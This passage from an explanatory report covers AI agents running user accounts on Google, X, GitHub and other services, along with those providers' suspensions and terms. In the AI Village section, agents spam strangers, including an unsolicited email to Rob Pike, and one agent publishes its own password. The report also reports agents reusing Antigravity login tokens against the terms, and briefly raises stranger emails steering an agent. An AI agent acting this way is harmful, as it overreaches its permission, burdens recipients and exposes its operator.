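In June the project blamed a breach of X's API policy, and in August it blamed X's commercial motives. Both could be true, because a platform can enforce a real rule selectively against a competitor. A trial might have forced X to explain its decision, but the two sides agreed to end the case (MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents*). In December 2025 a federal court in Texas granted Eliza Labs' own motion to dismiss the antitrust claims with prejudice, which means the company can't bring them again (MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025)). Either a private settlement or a weak case would explain this ending. No court ruled on whether X had acted lawfully.

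The case is also an imperfect example of an agent losing its account. X suspended the accounts of people who make agent software, and the project's statements about the suspension don't show that an agent was posting from either account.

### AI Village: failures alongside accounts that kept working

AI Village is a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage in which AI agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise. It began in April 2025 with four agents and has grown to more than 15. The organisers publish what the agents do, so outsiders can see accounts that caused no trouble as well as those that did.

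According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the organisers give each agent accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Google Workspace, the version of Google's services for organisations. The agents therefore don't have to get through Google's sign-up checks on their own, and their mailboxes aren't consumer accounts. But some agents have used "Sign in with Google" to join other services, including X, the newsletter platform Substack and Printful, which prints and ships merchandise.

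Agents have lost some accounts. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that Reddit banned o1, an OpenAI model, in 2025. AI Digest's *Holiday* describes how a Gemini agent lost its X account in June 2025. The agent couldn't get into its Google account, so it posted a request for help to Google on X and included its password. X immediately suspended the account. The agent later explained that it had hoped the password would prove it was the rightful owner.

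Another AI model wrote that summary, and the organisers warn that it may contain mistakes. If it is accurate, X's suspension was reasonable, because the agent had just published a password. Google may have locked the agent out because it entered its password wrongly, rather than as an anti-abuse measure. The agent's browser was failing to register clicks and lagging behind its typing.

In September 2025, the agents tried to recruit people for an experiment, but CAPTCHAs and platform errors hindered them, and they got 39 of the 126 responses they needed, according to the project's timeline on AI Digest. The next month they gave up on a blocked Reddit campaign and emailed more than 50 charities instead.

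Many accounts kept working. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, sold about $200 of merchandise and gained 98 Substack subscribers. One Claude model attracted hundreds of followers on X that year, while a newer OpenAI model barely reached ten followers in 2026. Fundraising was also weaker in 2026, which Tekofsky attributes mainly to people losing interest, not to anything X did.

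The agents' email caused more friction with people than with Google. In two weeks of autumn 2025, several Claude agents sent about 300 messages to charities and game journalists. Most contained errors, and the agents had invented most of the addresses. At Christmas, the organisers told the agents to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025) reconstructed one result from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Claude Opus 4.5 found an email address for Rob Pike, a creator of the Go programming language, in a code contribution on GitHub. It wrote him a thank-you note and sent it through Gmail's ordinary web page.

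Pike responded furiously in public. The programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum also complained, according to the project's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. Willison objected that the organisers had let agents write to strangers without human review.

The organisers stopped it by instructing the agents not to send unsolicited email, and admitted that they should probably have done so during the earlier campaign. They later required the agents to get human approval before contacting people, except when replying. Willison first thought that disabling the agents' Workspace accounts would be better than an instruction, but then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open a webmail account elsewhere.

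Google evidently didn't stop the agents' email, since the Village was still issuing Workspace accounts in 2026. The n8n user, by contrast, reports losing a Google Cloud project over a workflow that sent no mail. The two used different products, and Google may have filtered some of the Village's messages without anyone noticing. Still, complaining directly to an operator may help when automated enforcement has missed the problem.

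### What case reports can show

A single well-documented case can prove that something can happen, such as Meta locking a business out over Meta's own agent, but cases can't show how often it happens. Suppose a million agents run on consumer accounts, providers suspend 0.1% of them by mistake, and one in a hundred of those operators complains publicly. That produces ten complaints. If there were only 10,000 agents and providers mistakenly suspended 10% of them, the same complaint rate would also produce ten complaints, although the risk to each operator would be 100 times higher.

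The operators who complain are also unusual. ElizaOS had 149,000 followers and enough money for a lawsuit. Thomas had an agent that could write to every office it could find, at almost no cost to him. Koebler has received many AI-generated emails from people whose chatbots or agents advised them to take minor technical problems to a journalist. As more people use agents this way, reports of wrongful suspension could multiply even if providers make no more mistakes than before.

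Operators also tend to leave out what they did wrong, or may not know. An agent that works overnight can send messages its owner never reads, so an owner who says "it only answered customers" may be honestly mistaken. Providers have logs but rarely publish them. Google's notice to Zarebczan is the only one in these cases in which the company itself says it suspected automation. Lawsuits could reveal more, but Eliza Labs dropped its claims before any ruling, and Thomas's case has only just begun.

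People whose agents have answered mail for a year without trouble have little reason to post about it on a forum. AI Village partly makes up for these missing reports, but its agents work four hours a day on weekdays, mostly from accounts that people set up for them. An agent that runs every half hour in a shopkeeper's personal Gmail may fare better or worse, and nobody has published a comparable record for a group of operators like that shopkeeper.

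## Why did Google suspend users who connected outside agents to its AI subscriptions?

In February 2026, Google cut off paying subscribers who had used their AI subscriptions to power OpenClaw and similar agents. The dispute was initially about computing costs, but it became about email because subscribers use the same login for Google's models and Gmail, and many feared that losing access to the models would also mean losing their email.

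### A flat price for an agent that never stops

Antigravity is Google's AI programming tool. Subscribers to the AI Pro plan, or to AI Ultra at about $250 a month, get an allowance of Gemini use with it. The open-source agents OpenClaw and OpenCode could send a subscriber through Antigravity's login, keep the OAuth token that Google issued, and use it to make their own requests to Antigravity's backend servers. Those requests came out of the subscriber's flat-price allowance. *Google 強調* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, explains that heavy users did this to save on API fees.

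A flat price depends on most customers using less than their full allowance. A programmer stops to read the results, eat and sleep, but an OpenClaw agent activates 48 times a day on its default schedule. One subscriber on Google's forum had assumed that using Gemini outside Antigravity was fine because the amount of usage stayed the same. This reasoning has some merit, since the allowance caps what each subscriber can cost Google, but Google can offer a generous allowance only if few people use all of it. Some suspended users accused Google of overselling its capacity, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). That accusation is compatible with Google's own complaint of overload, since both imply that its servers could not handle the demand from everyone who had paid.

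### The February suspensions

Reports of suspensions spread over the weekend of 21 and 22 February. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote on X that "a massive increase in malicious usage" had badly degraded the service and that Google had needed a quick way to shut these users out. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* quotes the post. According to PiunikaWeb, Google blocked accounts where most of the activity came from outside Antigravity, in many cases over 90%. That percentage doesn't measure how much load the accounts caused, so outsiders can't check the claim of overload. Mohan also acknowledged that some of the users hadn't known they were breaking the terms, which makes "malicious" a poor description of those users.

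VentureBeat suggests a commercial motive as well. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was hiring Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, and the suspensions stopped a program with ties to a rival from using Google's best models. Rivalry may have made Google less patient, but it doesn't explain the rule very well. The blog post *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026) reproduces Google's FAQ, which also barred OpenCode and Claude Code from using the Antigravity login. The FAQ recommended an API key to anyone who wanted to run an outside coding agent on Gemini, so Google was evidently willing to serve these agents at the API price.

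Many of the subscribers objected mainly to how Google had enforced the rule. In the forum thread *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, the first poster describes losing access with no email or grace period, while Google kept charging for the plan. Other subscribers had waited days for an answer. Google Cloud support sent people to Google One support, which sent them back. Google refused to refund one person who had just paid for another month. A few subscribers defended the company. One thought the terms were clear that subscriptions were for official tools and API keys were for everything else. Another remembered a warning from Google but called it "pretty poor".

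The terms were less clear than the first of these defenders believed. The forum post *Important Reminder* quotes the rule at the time, which prohibited "using the Service in connection with products not provided by us." Taken literally, that would cover a programmer who used Antigravity on a project with another company's database. Google later added the example of "using OpenClaw with Antigravity OAuth", which appears in the thread *Abount the this service has been disabled*. By 27 February its FAQ also named OpenClaw, but Google had already suspended people.

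That day Google reversed the suspensions but kept the rule. The Antigravity team announced on X that it was letting back in everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. Mohan had earlier promised a way back only for "eligible" users, according to PiunikaWeb. A message in the Google forum thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* announced a "system-wide automated unban", and a user there confirmed being back. The Antigravity team also promised clear steps for restoring access in future.

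### Suspended again

The new steps included an appeal form, which quickly restored access for some people but didn't always solve the underlying problem. In the forum thread *Appeal*, an AI Pro subscriber says they blamed their first suspension on OpenClaw, accepted the third-party rule on the form, and regained access in three days. Google then suspended them again, although they had not gone back to using OpenClaw with their Google login. They now suspected an extension that automatically sent messages to Antigravity to make the usage quota reset sooner. If so, Google had accepted an appeal based on the wrong cause, and the extension had kept running. A notice identifying the program or pattern of requests behind the first suspension could have prevented the second.

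Other users also lost access after the February amnesty. In *Request for Account Review*, a user lost access to Antigravity and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool, in mid-April and later concluded that testing OpenCode was the likely reason. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a user suspected that the cause was an outdated version of Antigravity on an old Mac, and had submitted the appeal form several times without a response.

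Some users deny having connected anything. In *Appeal Request*, a user who lost access on 23 June reports using only the official program on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* includes the results of commands that searched the user's computer for OpenCode and OpenClaw and found neither. This is weak evidence, because anyone could uninstall the programs before running the search, but an honest user has little better to offer. Google has not published how many of these appeals succeeded.

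### Did anyone lose a whole Google Account?

In February, Mohan said that Google had cut only Antigravity access and that Gmail, YouTube and Photos still worked. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told VentureBeat the same. But several users said on X and Hacker News that they had lost their entire Google Accounts.

Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording. The subscriber who started the $250 thread writes "My account was silently disabled", but the Google notice quoted in the post begins "This service has been disabled in this account", which describes the loss of one service. Others on the forum who wrote "account banned" could have meant the same thing, so some people who reported losing their accounts had probably lost access only to certain tools.

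Mohan's claim that only Antigravity was affected was also too narrow. Users lost Gemini CLI too, and one reported on the forum that they had lost Deep Research, a feature of the ordinary Gemini app. These losses aren't evidence that anyone lost their mail.

Better evidence comes from a screenshot that @iamlukethedev posted on X. PiunikaWeb describes it as an email in which Google said it had disabled the user's Google Account for a policy violation. The email did not mention OpenClaw or give an exact reason. PiunikaWeb adds that some notices urged people to restore access before Google deleted their data, a warning that makes much more sense for a whole account than for a coding tool.

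Both sides could also be right. DeepakNess links to a post by someone who had connected Gmail to OpenClaw and lost their entire Google Account without ever using the Antigravity login. Google's defences against hijacking could have caused this separately, by mistaking the agent for a hijacker. If so, Mohan would have accurately described what the Antigravity team had done, while another Google system locked some of the same people out of their entire accounts. Anyone who ran OpenClaw on both Gemini and Gmail would naturally have attributed the lockout to the suspension they had read about.

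This explanation fits the evidence, but there is very little evidence. DeepakNess found only one such post, and neither that post nor the screenshot shows what triggered Google's systems. Several commenters in a Hacker News thread, RyanShook's *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access* (2026), flatly deny that anyone lost a whole account, but they had no access to Google's records either. Most people Google suspended for using the Antigravity login probably kept their mail, though a few OpenClaw users probably lost their whole accounts, for reasons Google never made public.

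### The false positive of November 2026

The question came up again on 28 November, when a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled secondary Google Account. Millions of people saw it. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports Noah's explanation that Antigravity had blocked him from using its models until he completed an identity check, and that Google disabled the account while he was trying to complete it.

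In its notice, Google instead said that someone seemed to have created or used the account together with multiple other accounts to violate its policies, and that a computer program or bot might have been responsible. Google would consider the account for deletion from 24 October 2027. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) and *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) describe this wording.

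Google restored the account within a day. Noah then wrote that Antigravity had not caused the suspension. He said he had set off Google's fraud detection by activating a gifted trial on an account he had not used for a while. Mohan confirmed this. On 30 November Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had "nothing to do with AI usage", and attributed it to automated systems that check for signs of hijacking or abuse. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also blamed automated security signals.

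Noah's suspension was a well-confirmed false positive, since Google and Noah agree about what happened. It also shows that a notice may not reveal the real cause of a suspension. The notice mentioned bots and multiple accounts, but Google had not caught an AI agent. The company later explained that a long gap and a new trial had made the account look hijacked or abused. An agent operator who received the same notice would probably have blamed the agent and switched it off unnecessarily.

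"Nothing to do with AI usage" is accurate in a narrow sense, since Noah's use of the models didn't trigger the suspension, but he ran into it while trying to start using them. On 24 November, Google also locked the account of another user, Will Papper, on suspicion of hijacking after a purchase of a Gemini-related subscription, according to the Japanese technology site すまほん!!'s *Google、アカウント停止問題は「誤検知」でAntigravity利用と無関係と説明。* (2026). Papper thought getting it back would have taken 30 days without a contact at Google. Two cases can't establish that starting a subscription is risky, but a fraud filter might plausibly look for this pattern, because a thief with a stolen login might also activate a trial on a neglected account.

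To reduce such errors, Google promised to review its detection and greatly expand verification by text message. Pichai wrote that more people would be able to unlock their accounts "in seconds, without waiting on us." Google also said that a temporary lock doesn't delete mail, photos or files. Text verification would have suited Noah's problem, because he was the rightful owner and only had to prove it.

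Noah's quick recovery also depended on publicity. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind promised on X to fix the problem after another developer said they were afraid to use a Gemini subscription. Sharma points out that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

Another complaint from the same weekend shows how a penalty on one Google service can affect others without an account-wide suspension. Ed Andersen, a developer, tried to pay for fried chicken with his Android phone, and Google froze his payments account. That stopped his advertising income from AdSense, and YouTube then suspended his channel from its revenue-sharing programme. A payments freeze can harm a business nearly as much as losing its email. Andersen did not report losing his whole account, but Elon Musk and others retold the story as if he had.

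### What the revised terms allow

On 1 December, Mohan announced new terms for Antigravity. Google had previously threatened to suspend or terminate a violator's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts", which left people unsure how far a penalty could extend. The new terms, quoted in Sharma (2026), *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, provide for "suspension of your Antigravity access with an appeal path for re-enablement" and add, "This will have no impact on your broader Google account."

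Google also changed its terms for outside software. Antigravity's harness is the part of the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Google now lets other agents use the unmodified harness in several ways, but still forbids them to take the login token and bypass the harness. The table follows the comparison of old and new terms in すまほん!!'s *AIでGoogleアカウントBAN問題、利用規約改定！違反でも「影響なし」、他ハーネスからの呼び出しも明確化* (2026).

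| Use of an Antigravity subscription | Since 1 December |
|---|---|
| Another agent takes the Antigravity token and calls Gemini itself | Forbidden |
| Another agent hands a task to the unmodified Antigravity program | Allowed |
| A script runs Antigravity with no window open | Allowed |
| Antigravity merely relays another agent's requests to the model | Forbidden |
| Several people share one person's allowance, or someone resells it | Forbidden |

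An OpenClaw user could therefore have the agent pass a programming job to Antigravity and collect the result. But Google's distinction between handing over a task and relaying a request is not entirely clear. For example, an agent that sent Antigravity hundreds of tiny tasks a day would be hard to classify.

The new line also suggests that Google cared about more than server load. A script can run Antigravity all night and might use as much computing as OpenClaw did with a borrowed token. VentureBeat argued in February that model providers want the usage data and subscription revenue from keeping customers inside their own programs, and the December terms fit that motive. They also fit a technical motive, since Google can limit or improve the requests its own program makes but cannot do this for OpenClaw's requests.

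The promise about the broader account is valuable because Google's terms now include what the company claimed to be doing in February. But the promise is narrower than some headlines suggested, covering only penalties for breaking Antigravity's rules. It does not cover errors by the anti-hijacking systems, like the one that locked out Noah, or penalties for sending spam through Gmail. Google's general terms, discussed in the next section, still apply to those.

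Google was less definite about warnings. In its statement of 30 November, it said its "standard approach" to violations in Antigravity or Gemini was to warn the user and then disable only the service concerned. If the many subscribers who reported no warning are right, the February suspensions didn't follow that approach. The sentences Sharma quotes from the new terms include an appeal but no promise of advance notice.

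The new terms don't help the pottery shopkeeper, because her OpenClaw agent runs on a ChatGPT subscription and uses Google only for mail and files. If Google mistook the agent for a hijacker, she could still lose the whole Google account.

### Anthropic's rule and a company that also runs the mailbox

Anthropic also reserves subscription logins for its own applications, and it can enforce the rule without notice. On paper, Antigravity subscribers now have better terms, because they can appeal and have written permission to call the official program from other agents.

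Anthropic's enforcement has been harder to predict. According to VentureBeat, the company introduced technical checks in early 2026 to stop outside programs such as OpenClaw from posing as Claude Code. Yet one subscriber whom Google suspended in February wrote that their Anthropic and OpenAI plans still worked with OpenClaw. By June, Anthropic itself was acknowledging that people used its plans this way, so an operator can't tell from the written rule alone whether Anthropic will enforce it.

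Google and Anthropic both objected to OpenClaw because of the gap between subscription and API prices, but developers were far more afraid of Google. Morgan Linton, one of those who put off trying Google's new model in November, explained in a post quoted by Copes that with Claude, Grok or Codex, "you just lose access to a coding tool, not your personal email". If Anthropic suspends a Claude subscriber, they can switch OpenClaw to another company's model the same day, but switching models would not restore a lost Gmail address.

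Users can fear losing their mailbox for breaking Antigravity's rules even if Google has never punished anyone that way, and the evidence that it has is weak. A company that supplies both the model and the mailbox runs several enforcement systems on one account, each checking for different things, but the customer sees only that Google has disabled something. When a suspension soon follows a new subscription or a new agent, the customer has no good way to find out which system caused it, and each unexplained case makes the next one more alarming.

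Holding both kinds of records could also help a company avoid mistakes. Google could have seen that Noah was in the middle of its own identity check when it disabled the account. Meta could have known that the agent running a countertop company's pages was Meta's own, but neither company's enforcement system prevented the error.

Some developers responded in November by suggesting a spare Google Account for trying new Gemini models, which would protect their main mailbox from a penalty. But Noah's account was also a spare, and it looked suspicious partly because it had gone unused for a long time. The same filter is more likely to flag a spare account than one in daily use, although losing a spare does much less harm.

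Commenters in the Hacker News thread preferred to move their mail to their own domain, because a domain's owner can switch email providers without telling every contact. The pottery shop already has a domain, which the shopkeeper could use for customer mail and password resets. If Google then suspended her account, she could change the domain's settings to send new messages to a different provider. She would have to keep paying for the registration and be able to sign in to the registrar without a code sent to Gmail.

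## What do terms of service say about accounts used by software?

Account providers wrote most of their rules on automation to stop spam and scraping, so anyone who runs an agent for legitimate purposes has to work out how those rules apply to it. The rules also vary widely, even among services owned by Microsoft. LinkedIn bans bots altogether, Outlook's mail service has no such general ban, and GitHub lets people register accounts that only software uses.

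The table compares four companies on five points. Google's general terms (Google, 2026) took effect on 30 July, and Gmail's policy dates from November 2025. GitHub's current terms took effect in April 2026. Microsoft's services agreement (Microsoft, 2025) took effect in September 2025, and the company's summary of the 2026 revision (Microsoft, 2026) lists no notable changes to the rules on accounts or conduct. X spreads its rules over several documents, and the newest took effect on 9 October 2026.

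| | Google and Gmail | Microsoft | X | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold an account? | A person, or an organisation through its representative | A person, who may sign up for a business | For API access, someone old enough to make a contract | A person or organisation |
| May software open it? | Gmail dropped its explicit ban; "fake accounts" are forbidden | The services agreement only forbids "creating fake accounts", but Microsoft elsewhere bans sign-up by bots | X describes automated accounts as created by people | No |
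| May software operate it? | Yes, if it doesn't mislead people | No general ban, but spam and "automating inauthentic activity" are forbidden | Only through the official API; AI replies need approval | Yes, in a machine account |
| Is a label or a link to a human required? | No label, but users must not pass AI content off as human | Not in the general conduct rules | Both, according to X's guide for developers | A human must register the account and answer for it |
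| Who answers for what the software does? | The holder, for "what you do" with the account | The holder, for all activity | The holder, including for connected apps | The machine account's owner |

An operator who breaks one of these rules breaches a contract. The next section covers whether doing so can also be unlawful.

### Bans on automating an ordinary account

LinkedIn has the strictest rule of the companies compared here. Its agreement, which ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, dates to 3 November 2025 and quotes, forbids users to "use bots or other automated methods to access the Services". The same clause bars adding contacts or sending messages by such methods, and it limits users to the interfaces that LinkedIn expressly provides. The quoted wording has no exception for a user's own account or for well-behaved bots. The pottery shopkeeper would be in breach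 even if her agent only opened her LinkedIn page each morning to see whether a gallery had written.

The chat service Discord also bans the automation of ordinary accounts, which it calls "self-bots", and may terminate an account it finds being run this way. But it lets developers create separate bot accounts for automation, which log in with a token instead of a username and password. An operator can therefore use a bot account to have an agent answer questions in a group chat, but has no permitted way to have an agent handle their own private messages, because people send those to the operator's ordinary account.

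Proton's rules cover how accounts are created. Its terms for Lumo, its AI assistant, restrict accounts to "persons or legal entities" and say that Proton will terminate any registered by bots. For Proton Mail, it forbids creating large numbers of free addresses. Proton uses machine learning to group free accounts that seem to have one owner, and when a group grows too large, it emails a warning to some of the accounts in it. If the sign-ups continue, it suspends accounts. This is fairer than most procedures, but it depends on someone reading the warning. Where agents hold the mailboxes, the warning may reach only an agent, which could file it as routine mail.

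### One permitted route on X

X permits much more automation than its enforcement campaign suggests. X's *Automation rules* (2026), updated in April, encourage developers to broadcast useful information automatically and to "try new things that help people". An automated account may post weather data or news feeds and answer direct messages from people who wrote to it first. The rules prohibit it from liking posts or hiding replies.

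All of this has to go through the official API. X warns that other methods, "such as scripting the X website", may lead to permanent suspension. X's general terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use and No-Scraping Restriction*, have a similar but vaguer rule that limits users to the "currently available, published interfaces" that X provides. The automation rules prohibit an agent from clicking through the website, even though the website is arguably a published interface under the general terms.

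X restricts automated replies more than automated posts. The recipient must have asked for a reply or clearly indicated that they want one, for example by replying to one of the account's posts. Following the account is not enough. The automated account may then send one reply per interaction, and must offer an easy way to opt out. A bot that uses AI to write its replies also needs X's "prior written and explicit approval".

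Suppose the pottery shop's social page is on X. An agent using the API could announce a new glaze without special permission. If a follower replied to ask whether the bowls are dishwasher-safe, that would invite an answer, but the agent would still need X's approval to post one. The shopkeeper's agent uses a browser instead of the API, so even its announcements break X's rules.

X also requires more consent for automated actions than an OAuth grant. The developer of an app must describe the kinds of action it will take, get the user's express agreement to them, and stop immediately when the user asks. If the app's purpose changes substantially, the developer must ask again. This is more demanding than the permission screen described earlier, where a user might approve "posting" without knowing that the software will post overnight. The requirement suits an app with a fixed function better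 than a general-purpose agent, whose developer can't list in advance everything that users will ask it to do.

### The label that one X document omits

X's documents are inconsistent about labelling. Its undated help page *About automated account labels* says that X's automation rules require automated accounts to display a label and stay connected to a human-run account. The April 2026 text of those rules doesn't include this requirement, but X's developer guide does. The guide tells anyone running an automated account through the API to switch on the "Automated" profile label, name the operator in the account's bio and link the account to one that a human manages.

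The help page still refers to an invitation-only test group, so it may be out of date. The guide is a summary that points readers to separate binding terms, so an operator who omits the label may not have broken the contract. Relying on that possibility would be reckless, because X can suspend the account anyway and the guide lists "hiding bot identity" among prohibited activities.

A more practical difficulty is that X designed the label to show people that "the account is not human-run". The shopkeeper writes some of her page's posts herself and leaves the rest to her agent, so she would be telling followers that nobody writes there if she used the label, and concealing the agent if she didn't. She could open a separate, labelled account for the agent's posts, but she would lose the audience that made the original page worth automating.

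### Machine accounts on GitHub

GitHub has the clearest rules for accounts used by software. A human, not a bot, must register each account, but it can be what GitHub calls a machine account. The person who sets it up accepts the terms on its behalf, provides a valid email address and is responsible for what it does. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner remains ultimately responsible. GitHub's corporate terms define machine accounts the same way.

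GitHub also defines "user" to include a person or company that "directs the use of the Account in the performance of its functions." An operator who directs an account's use is therefore a user even if they never sign in. This definition suits agents because the person who matters is usually the one giving instructions, rather than the one who typed the password.

GitHub allows a person one free machine account in addition to one free personal account, so someone with 15 agents, as AI Village has, could not give each of them a free account. A machine account must also be "used exclusively for performing automated tasks", so its owner can't use it as a second personal account. Read very literally, this might stop the owner from signing in to correct an agent's mistake by hand, but GitHub presumably regards that as part of running the automation.

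A machine account lets GitHub identify whom to contact about a misbehaving agent, but GitHub does not promise in its account rules that a penalty on that account will leave the owner's personal account alone. Google now promises Antigravity users that a penalty will leave the rest of their account alone.

GitHub, Discord and X each have a category for accounts that only software runs, but none has a comparable category for delegated accounts, which a person and an agent use in turn. A delegated account is the usual arrangement for someone like the shopkeeper, who wants help with the accounts she already has.

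### A ban that disappeared from Gmail's policy

An earlier version of Google's *Gmail Program Policies* prohibited users from creating Gmail accounts "by automated means" and from buying or selling accounts. The current version, last updated on 13 November 2025, no longer contains that sentence, but people who advise against giving an agent its own Gmail account often assume that the policy forbids software to open one.

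Google may have dropped the sentence on automated sign-ups incidentally, without meaning to allow agents. The new version uses examples from YouTube and the Play Store, which suggests that Google was replacing Gmail-specific wording with language it could use across several products.

Google's enforcement didn't change after the update. In August 2026, nine months later, Google disabled the account that Tom Zarebczan's Grok Bot had opened, because a program might have created it. Google's general terms could justify this under their prohibitions on "creating fake accounts" or "bypassing our systems or protective measures". If Grok Bot solved a test meant to keep programs out, the second prohibition fits well. If Zarebczan solved it himself, Google would have to call the account fake, which is an odd description of a mailbox that a real person wanted for testing his own app.

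Google also changed its rule on replacement accounts. Under the earlier version, for example, a person whose account Google had disabled for abuse could not open another that "engages in similar activity". The current version forbids using multiple accounts or other methods for "a behavior that was previously prohibited". Google may respond to violations by restricting file sharing, removing some products or disabling the person's Google Account.

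Both versions are milder than X's rule, which bars the holder of a permanently suspended account from opening a new one. If Google disabled the shopkeeper's mailbox by mistake, she could open a second one to answer customers without repeating any abuse. But to be sure of avoiding the behaviour Google had objected to, she would need to know what it was. The n8n user who lost a Google Cloud project was told only of "abusive activities".

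### Automation that misleads

Gmail's policy still prohibits users from automating Gmail "in a manner that misleads or deceives users", whether to send, delete or filter mail. This implies that they may automate it in other ways. The earlier version also prohibited access to another user's account without that user's explicit permission, which seemed to allow access with permission. Google has since removed that sentence, so the current policy neither explicitly permits nor explicitly forbids delegated access.

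Google's general terms also prohibit using automated means on its services in violation of a page's machine-readable instructions, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that programs should not visit. An agent that clicks through web pages has to follow those instructions, while one that uses the Gmail API with the shopkeeper's permission doesn't visit the pages.

Another Google rule could affect the pottery shop more. Google lists "misleading others into thinking that generative AI content was created by a human" as an example of deceptive use. The shop's agent answers customers from the shopkeeper's address, perhaps signing with her name. Most customers will assume she wrote the replies herself, though she hasn't told anyone that she did.

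Google could read the clause either way. It appears in a list that begins with phishing and includes fake reviews, which suggests that Google had fraud in mind, and a customer who receives the correct opening hours has lost nothing. But the wording doesn't mention harm as a condition, and an unlabelled reply in the shopkeeper's name creates the belief that the clause describes. Google doesn't demand a label, but the easiest way for her to stay clear of the ban on misleading people is to add a line to the signature saying that an AI assistant answers routine mail.

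Microsoft's conduct rules forbid "automating inauthentic activity" as one example of fraudulent, false or misleading conduct. A network of bots praising a product would clearly qualify. An agent that sends the shopkeeper's invoices to her customers probably wouldn't, because the invoices and customers are real. However, Microsoft doesn't define the term in that clause, and X used nearly the same word in the suspension notices it mistakenly sent to many people in March.

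### What X's head of product has said

Nikita Bier's public statements are much stricter than X's written rules. In February, Bier threatened to suspend accounts with no human tapping on the screen, along with all associated accounts, "even if you're just experimenting". Social Media Today quotes this alongside a softer message, in which Bier said X aimed to support legitimate uses of agents but needed time to do it properly.

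Taken literally, Bier's warning about tapping on the screen would apply to every automated earthquake alert on X. Bier was presumably thinking of agents that work through the app or website, since developers could still use the official API. If so, the warning and the rules mostly agree, though the rules sound more welcoming to people who run automated accounts.

The July statement is harder to reconcile with the rules. When Bier announced the removal of 42,000 accounts, he objected to engaging with people through AI "without a human in the loop". In its written rules, X accepts AI reply bots that it has approved, even praises them for "timely assistance", and doesn't require a human to check each reply. An approved bot could therefore comply with the contract and still be what Bier considers contrary to X's mission. Search Engine Journal reports that some of the spammers had been using Grok,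 the chatbot built into X, to write their replies, and that X had blocked that method the day before. Evidently, a tool's availability on X doesn't mean that automated use of it is allowed.

X updated its automation rules in the same month it was suspending 208 accounts a minute. In a post that week, quoted by Roboin, Bier told readers to "pour one out tonight for the reply bots." The written approval procedure is compatible with the mass suspensions, because a company can invite honest developers to apply and remove everyone who doesn't. But X doesn't publish how many applications it approves, so small operators can't tell whether they have a realistic chance.

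An honest operator publicly links their bot to their own account, as X's guide for developers requires. If X carries out Bier's threat to suspend a bot "and all associated accounts", it can use that link to find the operator's account. A spammer who ignores the rule is harder to trace. There is no public evidence that X uses the link this way, and it may well treat labelled bots more leniently, but the guide contains no assurance that it will.

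### Who answers for what the agent does

All four companies hold the account's owner responsible, but their wording differs. Google's is the narrowest. It holds users responsible for "what you do" with the account and expects them to make a reasonable effort to protect it. If a stranger's email caused the shop's agent to forward a customer's address, the shopkeeper could argue that she had done nothing. Google could reply that she had connected the agent, or that leaving it open to instructions from strangers was not reasonable security.

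Microsoft's agreement makes the holder responsible for "all activity that occurs under your Microsoft account", so she would have no such argument there. Microsoft also applies its conduct rules to the use of "AI services that make decisions, or take actions, autonomously". That phrase refers to Microsoft's own services, so it covers its assistant, Copilot, more plainly than it covers OpenClaw. Users also agree to "assume all risk and liability" for outside apps, including bots, that they reach through Microsoft's services.

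X revised its responsibility clause in October. The January version, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for Posted Content* (2026), made users responsible for their use of X and for content, including prompts and outputs. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), the new terms make users responsible for their use of X's services "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf."

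The October clause makes users responsible for autonomous actions without giving them permission to automate anything, though some operators may take it as a sign that X now accepts agents. Its wording also covers features of X's services, and an outside agent such as OpenClaw is not obviously one. The clause changed very little for operators of outside agents, because the April automation rules already made them responsible for actions taken with the account or "by applications associated with your account".

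These clauses all apply whether or not the holder knew what the agent was doing. This is reasonable because the provider can't see the agent's instructions and has no contract with whoever wrote the software, whereas the holder chose the agent and can disconnect it. If the clauses excused holders whose agents had surprised them, spammers would all claim to have been surprised. But the rule leaves people like Shane Mac, whose banking agent posted his balance in a company channel, bearing the whole risk of mistakes that the software's makers understand better than they do.

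The sums at stake are also lopsided. Google limits its own total liability to $200 or a year's fees for the service, whichever is greater, and doesn't accept liability for lost profits or business opportunities. A business user must meanwhile indemnify Google, to the extent the law allows, if someone takes Google to court over that user's unlawful conduct or breach of the terms. The pottery shop would probably count as a business user although the account began as a personal one. So if its agent sent unlawful bulk mail and a recipient sued Google, the shop could owe Google's legal costs. If Google wrongly closed the mailbox in the week before Christmas, the contract would entitle the shopkeeper to very little. (Google's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.)

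These clauses apply only between the account holder and the provider. Google says its terms create no legal rights for other people. A customer whose address the agent had leaked would need some other basis for a claim against the shop.

### When the provider may suspend

Google's general terms protect customers somewhat more than the Gmail policy alone does. Google may suspend access or delete an account if the user materially or repeatedly breaches the terms, if the law requires it, or if the user's conduct harms someone, for example by spamming. It promises to give advance notice "when reasonably possible", explain its reason and let the user fix the problem first.

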